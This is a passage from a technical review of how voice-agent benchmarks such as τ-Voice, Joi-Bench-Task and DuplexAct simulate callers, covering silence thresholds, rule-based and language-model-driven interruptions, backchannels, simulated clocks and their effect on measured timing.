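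The network also adds delay, which varies from moment to moment, a variation called jitter. Suppose audio takes 60 ms to travel from the agent to the caller and another 60 ms to travel back. The agent then hears an interruption at least 120 ms after saying the word that prompted it. If the delay rises to 100 ms each way in the next run, the interruption arrives 80 ms later with the same settings. According to OpenAI, WebRTC can keep working when packets go missing or the two computers' clocks drift apart, and it can subtly stretch audio to cover a late packet. Stretching makes the call sound better but slightly alters the timing that the tester wants to measure.

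*τ-Voice* criticizes *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* because a tester can't precisely set when its simulated user interrupts, backchannels or yields. That is true, but partly because the simulated user is itself a speech model that controls its own timing. A real-time simulated user with fixed rules would be easier to control, though network delays and computing time would still affect when it speaks.

Real-time streaming is more realistic in one way, because the caller experiences the agent's delays as a customer would, including the time the agent spends on a slow search. In *τ-Voice*'s simulation, tool calls are instantaneous. A simulated clock can include such delays if the developers add them, as in *Joi-Bench-Task*, which assigns its tools running times of up to 60 seconds. But the developers have to decide how long each delay should be.

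### Reading the agent's words or hearing them

*τ-Voice* both stops the clock and gives its simulated caller direct access to the agent's transcript, but a test could do either without the other. If the caller relied on a speech recognizer that turned "seven" into "eleven", it might reject a correct booking, and the agent would fail because of the recognizer's error.

Conversely, a simulated caller that reads the agent's transcript can't notice a garbled name or number, because the transcript contains what the agent meant to say. Annotators listened to 91 failed calls and found the agent's speech intelligible in all of them, which is good evidence that unclear speech didn't cause many of these failures. The caller might still have behaved differently if it had listened, because a transcript also leaves out the intonation that helps people judge whether a turn is ending. Sierra accepts that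 it may need to reconsider using transcripts as voice models become more expressive.

The simulated user in *Full-Duplex-Bench-v2* listens to the model's audio. Lin and colleagues record the two parties on separate tracks and make transcripts with word timings only after the conversation, for scoring. The caller in *Joi-Bench-Task* normally reads a transcript aligned with the audio played so far. When an interruption depends on the agent reaching particular information, a speech recognizer transcribes the played audio and a language model checks whether the agent has reached it. This prevents the text from running ahead of the audio, but the recognizer may make errors.

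On a telephone call, the tester may have no choice. The telephone simulator in *Prompts versus Rules* receives only sound and can't pause the conversation, read the agent's transcript or see how much speech is waiting in a buffer. It has to work out from the sound when the agent has stopped speaking, and any text its language model needs must come from a speech recognizer, which adds delay and mistakes. Telephone sound is also poorer. OpenAI lists the common telephone format as 8,000 one-byte samples per second, a twelfth of the data in Lin and colleagues' frames.

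Testers can call a voice agent by telephone without any cooperation from whoever built it. For its *Voice AI benchmark experiments* (2026), Cekura, a company that tests voice agents, called nine live business agents, each built on a different platform. It ran each agent through the same ten scenarios three times, for a total of 270 calls. These were finished products on real phone lines, so the results include everything a customer would hear. When an agent was slow, though, Cekura couldn't tell from the audio alone whether the speech model, the rest of the agent's software or the phone line caused the delay.

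### Models that can't wait

The simulated clock works only if the service can handle pauses. *Joi-Bench-Task* runs four of its five commercial agents (OpenAI's Realtime 1.5 and Realtime 2, Grok Voice 3.0 and Gemini 3.8 Live) on a shared 200 ms tick clock that stops while the caller's language model and synthesizer work. The fifth, GPT Live 1.0, couldn't use that clock because it needs a continuous stream of audio paced in real time.

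OpenAI's documentation tells developers to supply audio at the speed of the original recording, and warns that sending a whole file at once doesn't simulate a live microphone. The likely reason for this advice is that GPT-Live manages listening and speaking continuously, instead of waiting for a separate detector to signal the end of a turn. It also hands reasoning to a second model, which would keep working if the audio paused. Lack of access to text doesn't explain the advice, since OpenAI promises transcripts of both sides in *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API* (2026).

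OpenAI avoids the problem because its GPT-Live caller is fast enough for real time. Its test program sends live audio in 20 ms frames. The program's 200 ms tick setting is used only for reports and doesn't affect when anyone speaks. GPT-Live's outgoing audio carries no timing information, so the program places it on a timeline as it arrives and plays it from a 400 ms buffer to smooth out irregular delivery. OpenAI cautions that the reported response times include this buffering and don't measure the model alone.

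Artificial Analysis' *语音到语音 AI 模型与服务商排行榜*, the Chinese edition of a leaderboard for speech models, describes the settings that Sierra provides for testing GPT-Live-1 on τ-Voice 2.0. Sierra's own simulated caller generates its speech in real time, and the voice model gets extra instructions to leave reasoning and tool calls to the model behind it. Every other model gets the standard caller and only the shared instructions.

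These changes make scores harder to compare. In *Joi-Bench-Task*, GPT Live 1.0 took an average of 2.53 seconds to stop after an interruption, and the other four models took 1.07 to 2.38 seconds. Some of that difference could come from the real-time connection. The English edition of Artificial Analysis' *Speech to Speech AI Model & Provider Leaderboard* lists GPT-Live-1 with its stronger reasoning model at 74.5% on τ-Voice, from a single trial, and Grok Voice 3.0 at 71.6%. If the two models were tested with the different callers and instructions that the Chinese edition describes, a three-point lead is too small to show which is the better agent.

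## Deciding when to speak by fixed rules

A caller that can listen and speak at the same time needs a way to decide when to speak. The easiest way is a fixed rule, and the simplest such rule is a silence threshold, where the caller replies once the agent has been silent for a set time.

The rule depends only on how long the silence lasts, so it treats an unfinished sentence like "the patio at seven is" the same as a complete question like "Which evening would you like?" It also produces only replies.

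### Choosing the length of the silence

Bayrak, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a Voice Agent Speak?*, used 1.94 hours of unscripted video calls between Turkish speakers to measure the trade-off between cutting in on pauses and answering late. They compared 578 silences at the end of a turn with 633 pauses after which the same person continued. A listener that spoke after 500 ms of silence would have cut in on 297 of the pauses, nearly half. To cut in on no more than a tenth of them, it would have had to wait 1.38 seconds at the end of every turn.

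Other conversations are easier to handle with a fixed threshold. *A Finite-State Turn-Taking Model for Spoken Dialog Systems* (Raux and Eskenazi, 2009) studied a telephone line that gave out bus times, where a fixed threshold of 555 ms corresponded to only about 6.3% cut-ins. The two papers may count cut-ins differently, but people answering "Where do you want to go?" presumably pause less than people chatting.

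A simulated caller that speaks after a fixed length of silence can interrupt the agent, because machines also pause partway through a turn. In a forum post, *Bad output when turn detection is not capturing complete thoughts*, a developer describes using OpenAI's voice model to call automated phone menus. With the default threshold of 500 ms, the model would answer fragments such as "What is your?" wrongly. Raising the threshold to 1,000 ms made this rarer but didn't stop it. When one menu asked for a date of birth and paused before giving an example, the model answered "Jan 1, 2025".

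A test meant to have no interruptions can therefore contain some by accident. Coval, a company that sells simulated callers, warns that its caller may talk over the agent even with interruptions switched off, because it can mistake a brief pause for the end of the agent's turn. Coval calls this realistic, which is fair up to a point, since people do it too.

The wait doesn't have to be the same every time. Raux and Eskenazi let it depend on how finished the turn seems. Their system starts speaking as soon as

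(1 − *P*) · *C*<sub>cut</sub> < *P* · *C*<sub>wait</sub> · *τ*

Here *P* is the probability that the other person has finished, *C*<sub>cut</sub> is the cost of cutting in, *C*<sub>wait</sub> is the cost of each millisecond of waiting, and *τ* is the length of the silence so far. *P* rises as the silence lengthens, because fewer mid-turn pauses last that long. In Raux and Eskenazi's live test, *C*<sub>cut</sub> was 5,000 and *C*<sub>wait</sub> was 1. Suppose that mid-turn pauses average 500 ms and follow the exponential distribution that they assume. The system then waits about 870 ms if the words before the silence make it 50% likely that the turn is over, and about 300 ms if they make it 90% likely.

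In ten days of real calls, this method answered 193 ms sooner on average than the fixed 555 ms threshold, without interrupting more often. There was less room for improvement in the Turkish calls. Adding a language model's estimate of whether the turn was complete saved only about 100 ms of the 1.38 seconds, probably because speakers often pause after a complete clause and then continue. Simple timing measures, such as how long the speaker's turn had lasted, separated turn ends from pauses about as well as the language model did, though neither did it very well.

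### Two thresholds and a few counters

The simulator in *Prompts versus Rules*, a paper from the business-phone company Dialpad, works over a telephone line and adds deliberate interruptions and backchannels using rules that are almost as simple. After 200 ms of silence, it decides whether to interrupt or backchannel, and after 500 ms, it decides whether to give an ordinary reply. *τ-Voice* waits one second by default before an ordinary reply.

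Two settings between 0 and 1 control the caller's manners. β is its tendency to interrupt and γ its tendency to backchannel, and at 0 the behaviour is off. At each 200 ms pause, the simulator works through the rules in this order:

1. It checks whether the agent's latest words are a question or a request. If they are, the caller neither interrupts nor murmurs.
2. It checks whether the caller may interrupt. The agent must have spoken for at least 10 − 8.5β seconds and at least 12 words in this turn, and the caller must not have interrupted this turn already. If all of that holds, the caller interrupts and the simulator skips the next step.
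3. It checks whether the caller may murmur. This can't happen in the agent's first turn of the call. In later turns, the first murmur needs at least 6 words from the agent, and each further one needs another 25 − 17γ words since the last.
4. If neither rule applies, the caller stays silent.

The simulated caller detects questions and requests by matching fixed patterns in the transcript from its own speech recognizer, such as a question mark at the end or an opening like "could you". This prevents some serious mistakes. Without it, the caller might murmur "mm-hmm" when the agent asks "Shall I book the table inside?", and the agent would reasonably take that as a yes.

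The formulas give these values for the three settings that the paper tested:

| Setting (β or γ) | Agent speech before an interruption | Words between backchannels |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 7.45 s | 19.9 |
| 0.7 | 4.05 s | 13.1 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 s | 8 |

Words come in whole numbers, so in practice the backchannel rule needs 20, 14 and 8 of them.

When the rules call for an interruption, a language model writes a short one based on what the agent has said so far, and a synthesizer turns it into speech. Both steps delay the interruption. Murmurs such as "mm-hmm", "yeah" and "right" are quicker because the simulator plays them from a small set of recordings made in advance.

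If the silence reaches 500 ms, a small language model uses the recent conversation to decide whether the caller should answer or keep waiting because the agent is still working. This check is meant for moments like the long silence after "Checking that now" in OpenAI's sample call. Ordinary replies therefore depend on a model, so the paper's description of its algorithm as free of models applies only to the decisions to interrupt and murmur.

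### The rules on the restaurant call

Suppose the restaurant's agent says, "I'm sorry, the patio at seven is booked. We do have a table inside at that time, or the patio is free at nine." It pauses for 250 ms after "booked", two seconds in, and again after "at that time", four and a half seconds in.

With only interruptions switched on, the caller doesn't interrupt at the first pause, because the agent has said 8 words and the rule requires 12. By the second pause the agent has said 17 words, and a caller with β at 0.7 or 1.0 interrupts. A caller with β at 0.3 doesn't, because that setting requires 7.45 seconds of speech.

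The two more impatient callers behave identically here, as they often would. At three words a second, an agent takes four seconds to say 12 words. The word minimum is then the stricter condition whenever β is above about 0.7, so raising β further has no effect. The 1.5 seconds in the table would be the limit only for an agent that spoke eight words a second.

With only backchannels switched on, the caller says "mm-hmm" after "booked" at any setting above zero, which is an odd response to losing the table they wanted. With γ at 1.0, the caller says it again after "at that time", because 9 more words have passed.

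When interruptions and murmurs are both switched on, the order of the rules matters. The interruption rule comes first, so the caller interrupts at some pauses where it might have murmured. If the agent then stops talking, the caller also loses the chance to murmur at later pauses in that turn. If the agent ignores the interruption, the caller can't interrupt that turn again but can still murmur, so it might ask about Friday, get no answer, and say "mm-hmm" at the next pause as if nothing were wrong. The paper avoids this complication by testing one behaviour at a time.

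The interruption rule can also fire after the agent has finished its turn. At 200 ms, the simulator can't yet distinguish a short pause from a silence that will reach 500 ms. If the agent has just finished a long statement, the caller may therefore "interrupt" after the agent has stopped, which amounts to a quick reply. The question test catches some of these cases, since agents often end a turn with a question. The paper leaves out silences of 500 ms or more when it counts opportunities, but they can be identified only from a recording.

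### What the settings mean

β sets how long the caller waits before it will interrupt. The rule has no randomness, so β = 0.3 does not mean that the caller interrupts 30% of the time. At that setting, the caller interrupts only turns that have a suitable pause after 7.45 seconds, and it interrupts all of them. At β = 0.01, it interrupts any turn with a suitable pause after about 9.9 seconds, but at β = 0 it never interrupts.

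How often this happens depends on the agent. One that answers in single short sentences would hardly ever be interrupted at any setting, while one that speaks for eight seconds before its first pause would be interrupted at that pause at all three settings. Dialpad chose its numbers to suit one commercial agent, whose median unbroken stretch of speech was 7.9 seconds, and cautions that the numbers may not suit faster or slower agents.

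The same is true of backchannels. Suppose an agent gives a 60-word explanation and pauses after words 5, 9, 18, 24, 31, 40 and 52. With γ at 0.3, the caller murmurs three times, after words 9, 31 and 52. At 0.7, it also murmurs three times, after words 9, 24 and 40. At 1.0, it murmurs five times. In Dialpad's tests, the rates did rise with each setting, though not in proportion.

### Why use such rules at all

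Fixed rules add almost no computation. The simulator has to transcribe the agent's speech anyway, and the rules only compare a few numbers at each pause. The simulator doesn't have to call a language model every second or two to decide whether the caller should say something. It also avoids the delay of waiting for the model's answer, which matters on a live telephone line.

Fixed rules are also easy to check. If a caller interrupts at an odd moment, a developer can look up the number of seconds and words that triggered the interruption. Given the same pauses and the same transcript, the rules make the same choice every time. A repeated call still won't be identical, because the agent may phrase things differently or pause elsewhere, but the caller's timing rules stay the same. That makes it easier to compare a patient caller with an impatient one.

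The drawback of fixed rules is that the caller's timing has little to do with what the agent is saying. The interruption rule is as likely to trigger on good news as on bad. Only the pattern match depends on the agent's words, and it can easily miss a request. For example, "I'll just need your phone number" has no question mark and doesn't begin with "could you". Unless the pattern list covers that wording, the caller may murmur "mm-hmm" and wait for the agent to go on, while the agent waits for the number.

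The rules also ignore how the voice sounds and use only whether someone is speaking. Bayrak and colleagues list intonation, loudness and the lengthening of the last syllables among the cues for the end of a turn. A voice activity detector treats 200 ms of silence the same whether it follows a rising or a falling tone.

The most serious limitation of these rules for testing full-duplex speech is that the caller can act only when the agent pauses. People often interrupt in the middle of a phrase, as the restaurant caller does after "I'm sorry, the patio at seven is". The rules can't reproduce that interruption at any setting, because the agent hasn't paused and has said only seven words. An agent with a fluent synthetic voice could talk for a long time without pausing, so it would face fewer interruptions than a more hesitant agent, regardless of how well it handles them.

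### Interrupting at random

Some testing tools use a cruder method that doesn't have this gap. LangWatch's *Interruptions*, part of the documentation for the open-source tool Scenario, describes a setting called `interruptProbability`. At 0.5, the simulated user interrupts about half of the agent's turns with a stock phrase shortly after the agent starts speaking. In the tool's source code, LangWatch's *Module scenario.voice.interruption* gives a default probability of 0.3 and a delay chosen uniformly at random between 0.5 and 3 seconds. The seven stock phrases include "Hold on a second" and "Wait, that's not right".

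Because the delay doesn't depend on the agent's speech, the interruption can land in the middle of a word or after the agent has finished. If the agent's reply lasts only 1.5 seconds, a delay drawn from that range will outlast it 60% of the time. A caller who says "Wait, that's not right" to a correct answer also creates a misunderstanding that the agent must sort out.

The program doesn't seem to match its own description, either. LangWatch's *Module scenario.scenario_executor*, the Python code that runs the conversation, makes one random draw before each agent turn. If the draw results in an interruption, the simulated user prepares its next message while the agent is still preparing its reply. The code sends that message as soon as it is ready and the agent has started speaking, apparently without the random delay. Testers can repeat the same draws by fixing the random seed.

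For some voice services, the tool sends a cancel command along with the caller's audio, and the agent stops speaking immediately. Such a test can show whether the agent recovers from an interruption, but not whether it would have detected one.

Coval's simulated caller interrupts on a timer rather than at random. It cuts in roughly every 90, 45 or 30 seconds, so a three-minute call contains about two, four or six interruptions, however many turns the agent takes. DeepEval's *Interruptions*, the documentation for a rival tool, calls its method "not a coin flip" because a language model reads the agent's words as they arrive and decides whether a real caller would cut in.

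## Asking a language model whether to speak now

Some developers show a language model the conversation every couple of seconds while the agent is talking and ask it whether the user should say something. They do this because a language model can distinguish good news from bad, unlike rules that count seconds and words. The model can also have the user speak in the middle of the agent's phrase, which the pause-based rules in *Prompts versus Rules* can't do.

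The best-documented example is *τ-Voice*, which publishes its prompts, its time settings and a tick-by-tick record of the call about the jigsaw puzzle.

### What stays fixed

The language model controls only part of the caller's timing. The rest follows set times:

| Situation | What the caller does by default |
|---|---|
| The agent has stopped talking | Waits for 1 s of silence, then replies |
| The caller itself spoke recently | Waits until 5 s after its own last words |
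| The agent starts talking over the caller | Talks for 1 s more, then stops |
| The caller has interrupted and the agent won't stop | Talks for up to 5 s, then stops |
| The agent is talking | Asks the language model every 2 s whether to interrupt and whether to backchannel |

An ordinary reply therefore starts at least one second after the agent stops. In the jigsaw call, three of the caller's replies start right after the fifth silent tick, the earliest the setting allows.

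The five-second wait keeps the caller from prompting a slow agent too often. In one case the caller says "Jigsaw first", gets no answer, and waits 5.2 seconds before trying again. But the wait also slows quick exchanges. Suppose the caller says "Friday" and the agent asks "What time?", finishing 2.5 seconds after the caller's last word. The caller then has to wait another 2.5 seconds before answering, unless a check during the question lets it interrupt.

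Even a murmur seems to restart this wait. The caller says "mm-hmm" during the agent's question about the exchange, then stays silent for 3.6 seconds after the question ends before saying "Yes, please." This reply comes 5.2 seconds after the end of the murmur, the same wait as after "Jigsaw first". A human agent might well have taken the silence for reluctance.

In the recorded call, the caller yields as the settings describe. It stops exactly one second after the agent starts talking over it on three occasions, and keeps talking through two shorter intrusions, "Hello!" and "I can help". According to Sierra's web page on *τ-Voice*, the language model also decides when to yield, but the call fits the fixed times in the settings better.

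No interruption in this call reaches the five-second limit. The six that the caller finishes last between 0.8 and 3.6 seconds. But a caller with more to say could keep talking over the other party for five seconds, whereas the median overlap in Switchboard's telephone calls was about a fifth of a second.

### What a two-second schedule does to the timing

Suppose the agent says something worth interrupting at a random point between two checks. The caller can't act on it until the next check, which is up to two seconds away. With checks every *T* seconds, the average delay is *T*/2 and the standard deviation is *T*/√12, which are 1 second and 0.58 seconds when *T* is 2. The model's computing time doesn't add to the delay, because the simulated clock is stopped while the model runs.

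The schedule is visible in the jigsaw call. Seven of the caller's eight interruptions, and its one murmur, start at 33.8, 41.8, 67.8, 93.8, 113.8, 121.8, 145.8 and 155.8 seconds, all separated by multiples of two seconds. The remaining interruption, at 84.4 seconds, follows exactly five silent ticks and looks like an ordinary reply that happened to overlap with the agent as it started speaking again.

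In the restaurant call, the agent says, "I'm sorry, the patio at seven is booked. We do have a table inside at that time." After two seconds, the caller has heard that the patio is booked. If a check comes then, the caller can ask "What about Friday?" just as the agent begins its second sentence. If the last check came one tick earlier, the next is at 3.8 seconds, and the caller interrupts on the word "time". The settings and the decision are the same in both calls, but in the second the caller has heard nearly all of the offer of an indoor table, so the same question turns that offer down.

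The checks are regularly spaced, so they probably follow the clock of the whole call rather than restarting with each agent turn. If so, a 1.2-second remark has a 60% chance of containing a check. A good moment for a murmur may last only half a second, and three out of four such moments would be missed.

Another problem with the schedule is that the caller can interrupt while the agent is talking but has to wait a full second once the agent stops. The caller therefore hardly ever leaves a gap of about 200 ms, the most common gap in human conversation.

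The caller's average timing can look human even if the caller never starts speaking in the first second after the agent finishes, when roughly half of human turn changes occur. Suppose the caller could answer a question one second before it ends, the model's first check after that point returns yes, and the agent finishes the question even if the caller interrupts. Half the time, a check falls within that second, and the caller overlaps the question by 500 ms on average. The other half of the time, the caller replies 1,000 ms after the question ends. The mean offset is ½ × (−500) + ½ × 1,000 = 250 ms, which is close to the averages in Heldner and Edlund's map tasks.

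### The interruption prompt

Each prompt contains the conversation so far, a note that the agent's latest sentence is unfinished, and an instruction to answer only "yes" or "no".

For interruptions, the language model is asked whether the user should cut in now. It should consider whether the user has heard enough to understand the agent, whether they have heard enough to have a response, question or correction ready, and whether the agent has just finished the sentence with the information they wanted. The only limit on interrupting is an instruction not to keep interrupting an agent that has said fewer than about five words.

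That is a low bar, because the studies of planning showed that most people have a response ready well before the other person finishes. They usually hold it back, but the prompt has no instructions for holding back or for what to do when unsure, and no limit on interruptions per turn.

A caller with this prompt should mostly answer questions early, and in the jigsaw call it does exactly that. These are the seven interruptions that fall on the two-second schedule, with a vertical bar where the caller comes in:

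| Time | End of the agent's question | Caller's words |
|---|---|---|
| 33.8 s | "or your f∣irst and last name and zip code?" | "I don't remember my email." |
| 41.8 s | "spelling them out for me?∣" | "Yeah. First name: M, E, I." |
| 67.8 s | "Which would you like to do fir∣st?" | "Jigsaw first." |
| 93.8 s | "exchange from, and∣ the new item ID?" | "No, I don't know the item ID." |
| 113.8 s | "Is that the one∣?" | "Yeah, that's it." |
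| 145.8 s | "Is that co∣rrect?" | "No, it should be four, four, five" |
| 155.8 s | "anything else I can h∣elp you with today?" | "Can you make sure all my orders use that address too?" |

All seven answer a question that the agent has finished or nearly finished. They are more like the man who gave his name during "please sir" than a caller who objects halfway through an explanation. An agent could handle all seven well and still be bad at stopping for a real objection.

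Part of the reason may be that the model making the decision isn't given any information about what the caller wants beyond the conversation itself. Only the conversation changes in the published prompt from one check to the next. The prompt doesn't include the caller's instructions or personality, so the model gets the same question whether the caller is patient or impatient.

The address in the jigsaw call shows why this matters. The caller's instructions give the house number as 445, but the caller hasn't mentioned it yet when the agent reads out 443, so the model that decides when to speak can't detect the mistake. The caller listens to the rest of the address and interrupts at "Is that co", about five seconds after the mistake if the agent spoke at a steady pace. A prompt that includes the right number produces the correction only after the caller has decided to interrupt. A polite person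 might also have waited, but this caller could have interrupted sooner only by luck.

### The backchannel prompt

The backchannel prompt is much more cautious. It allows a murmur only if the agent has completed at least two substantial sentences in its current turn ("Thanks for your patience" doesn't count) and the user has made no sound in the last three exchanges. The model should output "no" if the turn contains a question, if the agent is about to finish, or if there is any doubt. The target is roughly one murmur per four to six sentences of extended speech, and too few is better than too many. Four of the prompt's six short examples have the answer "no".

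These conditions for a murmur are hard to meet in a service call. *Prompts versus Rules* counted an average of 3.69 checks per agent turn in a sample of 20 *τ-Voice* calls, which implies turns of about 7.4 seconds. At three words a second, that is about 22 words, or two sentences. By the time the agent has said enough to warrant a murmur, it is probably finishing or asking a question, and either one rules the murmur out.

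The interruption prompt makes murmurs even rarer. The caller gets both answers at the same moment, and if both are yes, it interrupts instead of murmuring. Interruptions replaced three murmurs this way in the 20 calls. An interruption also counts as a recent sound, so it rules out murmurs for the next two or three exchanges. The caller is therefore likely to interrupt often and murmur very little, as the audit in *Prompts versus Rules* found.

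The language model doesn't always follow the conditions, either. *τ-Voice* presents the "mm-hmm" in the jigsaw call as a worked example of a yes decision. But the caller had said "Yeah, that's it" eight seconds earlier, in the previous exchange, so under the prompt's conditions the answer should have been no. The agent was also partway through a question, though the model could have ignored that because it was also instructed to disregard unfinished phrases. A fixed rule that counted exchanges would have kept the caller silent. With a language model, a developer can't tell from the criteria alone what the caller will do.

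### The cost of asking

The 20 calls contained 1,277 checks, or about 64 per call. Two questions at each check add up to about 128 requests per call just to decide whether to speak. Checking every second would halve the average delay to 0.5 seconds and need about 255 requests per call. Checking at every 200 ms tick would reduce the delay to 0.1 seconds and need about 1,280.

The requests also get longer as the call goes on, since each contains the whole conversation so far. Doubling the length of a call roughly doubles both the number of requests and their average length, so the model has to read about four times as much text.

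Checking more often would probably also change how often the caller interrupts. Suppose the model wrongly outputs yes at one check in ten, independently each time. During ten seconds of agent speech, five checks give a 41% chance of at least one unwanted interruption, and ten checks give 65%. Real answers wouldn't be independent, because the text hardly changes from one check to the next. Still, a developer who shortens the interval to improve the timing may end up with a caller that interrupts more often, even though the prompt is the same.

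*Prompts versus Rules* criticizes *τ-Voice* for making so many requests and producing almost no murmurs. This criticism is fair for the backchannel checks, but the requests for interruption checks are better justified because they let the caller cut into fluent speech in response to what the agent has said.

### What the words leave out

The language model decides from text alone, without the agent's intonation. If the agent says "We have a table inside", its voice might fall because the offer is complete, or stay level because it is about to add "or the patio at nine". The text is the same in both cases until the agent goes on. A question mark helps, but it comes after the last word, too late for the simulated user to answer early.

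The button-press experiment described earlier suggests this loss is real. In the Turkish calls, having a language model judge the words did little to shorten the wait.

The lack of audio probably affects interruptions less than backchannels. To decide whether the caller has an objection, the model mainly needs the agent's words. Backchannels depend more on the rising tones and short pauses that invite them, and the text contains neither. Adding audio would help little if the model still checked only every two seconds, because these cues would usually have passed before the next check.

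### A smaller model for the decision

*DUPLEXWORLD* (Bhosale, Rajgarhia and colleagues, 2026) builds on the code that Sierra released for *τ-Voice*. In this benchmark, simulated customers call banks, insurers and other companies, and simulated pedestrians ask for directions while they walk. OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna writes the caller's words, and claude-haiku-4.5, a small Anthropic model, answers the questions about interrupting and backchannelling.

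The small model answers two independent yes-or-no questions roughly every two seconds while the agent speaks, the same schedule as before. It is used only in the condition with realistic noise, because the caller in the clean condition never interrupts or murmurs.

A cheaper model makes sense here because the answer is only one word and the tests need it so many times. Bhosale and colleagues ran 3,825 conversations with 387 hours of simulated speech. If the agents did half of the talking, the small model answered well over half a million questions. Its speed affects how long the tests take to run but not the caller's timing, because the simulation's clock also stops while the model answers.

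The split also lets a developer replace the model that generates the caller's words and keep the one that decides when to speak. The timing will still change somewhat, because those decisions depend on a conversation that includes the new model's words. A wordier caller, for example, gets different replies from the agent, which create different moments to interrupt.

The two-second delay probably matters more for the pedestrians than for the customers, because a pedestrian may have reached the next corner by the time they speak, while a customer's booking is still pending when they object.

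### Several callers at once

Polling becomes awkward when several simulated people share one conversation. With seven of them, each check would take 14 questions. If each person independently had a 10% chance of wanting to interrupt, at least one would start speaking at 52% of the checks, and two or more would start together at 15% of them. A tester would have little control over who talked over whom and when, although real groups do talk over each other.

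*μ-Bench* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests voice agents with groups of two to seven simulated people. Each scenario has a plan of events, such as one diner asking to split the bill and another objecting. A scheduler follows the conversation and decides who speaks and when, without polling. A language model then writes that person's words from their private goals and permissions, the event the scheduler has chosen, and a record of what that person has heard. If someone cuts the agent off, the record contains only the words the agent had spoken. The clock stops while the simulator plans and synthesizes the speech, as in *τ-Voice*.

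Once the planned events are over and the users have been quiet for at least 30 seconds, the language model judges whether the conversation is complete. If it isn't, the participants can return for up to two more rounds.

Lin and colleagues publish the timings of one *μ-Bench* session, in which five people at a restaurant talk to the same agent. Of the nine requests, six start exactly 1.2 seconds after the agent finishes speaking. The first starts at the same time as the agent's opening remark. In the other two, a diner called Blake interrupts the agent 1.2 and 1.8 seconds into its replies. Every overlap in this session is between a diner and the agent.

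Blake's first interruption shows what can go wrong when a scheduler decides when he speaks. Another diner has asked for an equal split, and the agent has just started explaining that it can't split the bill. Blake cuts in to say that he is paying only for his own entrée and tea, and asks the agent not to apply the equal split to him. His request still makes sense as a reply to the other diner, and the agent still has to deal with it, but a person who was listening might have noticed that the agent was already refusing the split and let it finish.

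The advantage is that the interruption happens without depending on a language model to output "yes" at the right check, so a tester can see whether the agent handles Blake's objection. *Joi-Bench-Task* divides the work the same way for a single caller, with a controller that picks the moment and a language model that writes only the words.

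## Placing interruptions at chosen points

If a language model controls when the simulated caller interrupts, the situation a tester wants to study may never occur. In the jigsaw call from *τ-Voice*, such a caller replied early to questions seven times and never objected in the middle of an explanation. The tester can instead decide in advance what the caller will do, so that the simulator only has to find the right moment in the agent's live speech.

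Several 2026 benchmarks have the simulated caller interrupt at a chosen point. They differ in how closely the simulator has to follow the agent to find that point, and in whether the caller's words are also fixed.

### A fixed recording and a flexible moment

In *DuplexAct*, Dong and colleagues use a live simulator only where the user's timing depends on what the model is doing, and replay for everything else. To test stopping, holding the floor and recovering, the simulator plays a recorded lead-in that gets the model talking, then a recorded cue, which may be an interruption, a murmur or someone talking in the background. Between the two, GPT-5.4 reads the model's transcript once a second and decides whether the cue would fit yet. It also receives information about the cue and a reference response, which is what the other speaker says in the benchmark's own version of the conversation.

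Some models produce their transcript faster than their speech, so the simulator keeps the text that GPT-5.4 receives synchronized with the audio, much as *τ-Voice* does.

Suppose the lead-in asks for the patio at seven, the cue is "What about Friday?", and the patio is full in the reference response. GPT-5.4 has an obvious place for the cue if the agent also reports a full patio, but not if the agent books the table. If GPT-5.4 finds no suitable moment in the allowed time, the simulator plays the cue anyway, so this caller would ask about Friday after getting the table they wanted.

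Dong and colleagues can still score such a forced trial if the model was speaking when the cue began. They don't report how many cues they had to force, so it is hard to judge how well the cues usually fit. Human annotators confirmed the labels on a tenth of the test items, but the annotators judged the benchmark's own conversations, not the live ones with the models under test.

A cue is most likely to fit badly when it corrects something. These cues come from recordings of people, and the model under test may not make the mistake that the person in the recording was correcting. In one example, the user interrupts to correct the impression that a graduation was long ago, but the model may never give that impression. A murmur or a background voice avoids this problem because either could occur during almost any reply.

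With one check per second, the cue comes half a second late on average, compared with one second in *τ-Voice*. But this conversation is live, so the model being tested keeps talking while GPT-5.4 produces its decision, and a model that gives short answers may have finished by the time the cue plays. In the test of stopping, the published figures imply that Gemini 3.1 Flash Live was speaking at the start of the cue in 195 trials, and the open-source model Freeze-Omni in only about 95. Both were tested on the same recordings, but their scores are based on different subsets.

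### When the model should interrupt the user

In the test of interrupting, the roles are reversed and the model should interrupt the user. The user's recording describes something dangerous, such as using a GPS while driving, or a problem the model could help with. GPT-5.4 judges whether the model's speech is an attempt to take the turn or only a murmur. If it is an attempt, the simulator stops the user's recording. Otherwise the recording plays to the end.

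This step keeps the driver from talking over the warning, but it also makes the simulated user stop talking whenever GPT-5.4 detects an attempt to take the turn, even if the interruption is useless. Moshi cut in early enough in 67.5% of the trials, but none of those interruptions gave the help or warning the user needed. Many people would have ignored Moshi and kept talking, which would have tested whether it persisted or gave up.

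GPT-5.4's judgement controls only the user's audio and doesn't count towards the score. To succeed, the speech model must start a real interruption at least one second before the user's speech ends. For this to be fair, the speech has to end where the full recording ends, even if the simulator cuts it off earlier. Otherwise, a good interruption would fail whenever the simulator responded to it by stopping the recording within a second.

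### Waiting for a tool, a report or a particular item

*Joi-Bench-Task* fixes the purpose of each intervention but not its wording. Its controller has three kinds of trigger:

| The controller waits until | How it knows | What the caller does |
|---|---|---|
| A tool has been running for a set time | The tools' start and finish events | Asks about progress, changes the priorities, or adds or withdraws a request |
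| The agent starts reporting results aloud | Speech recognition on the audio played so far, once the results are in | Asks the agent to pause |
| The agent has said a particular item aloud | The same speech recognition, with a language model checking for the item | Asks a follow-up question |

The tools are simulated and have fixed running times, which gives the caller time to intervene. In the tests with several requests, the first five tools take 60, 15, 5, 5 and 5 seconds. In the tests of questions about progress, each tool takes 60 seconds. For the spoken reports, the tools return five items immediately, so the caller can interrupt partway through the list.

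The test cases also give the caller plausible reasons to interrupt even when the agent has said nothing objectionable. A driver might ask for the charging stations first because the battery is low, or withdraw a request because a relative has already answered it. Someone listening to a report might ask for a pause to attend to something else.

*Joi-Bench-Task* checks its caller with three measures:

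- The *behaviour delivery rate* is the share of planned interventions that the caller delivered with the intended meaning.
- The *intervention-window hit rate* is the share that fell within the planned part of the conversation. It uses the time at which the caller actually started speaking, not the time at which the controller triggered the intervention.
- The *clarification-response rate* is the share of the agent's clarification questions that the caller answered properly from the information in the test case.

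The first two were 99.86% (699 out of 700), and the third was 100%, with 92 questions answered in 69 conversations. In the one failure, the agent made incorrect tool calls and kept asking about the same detail until time ran out.

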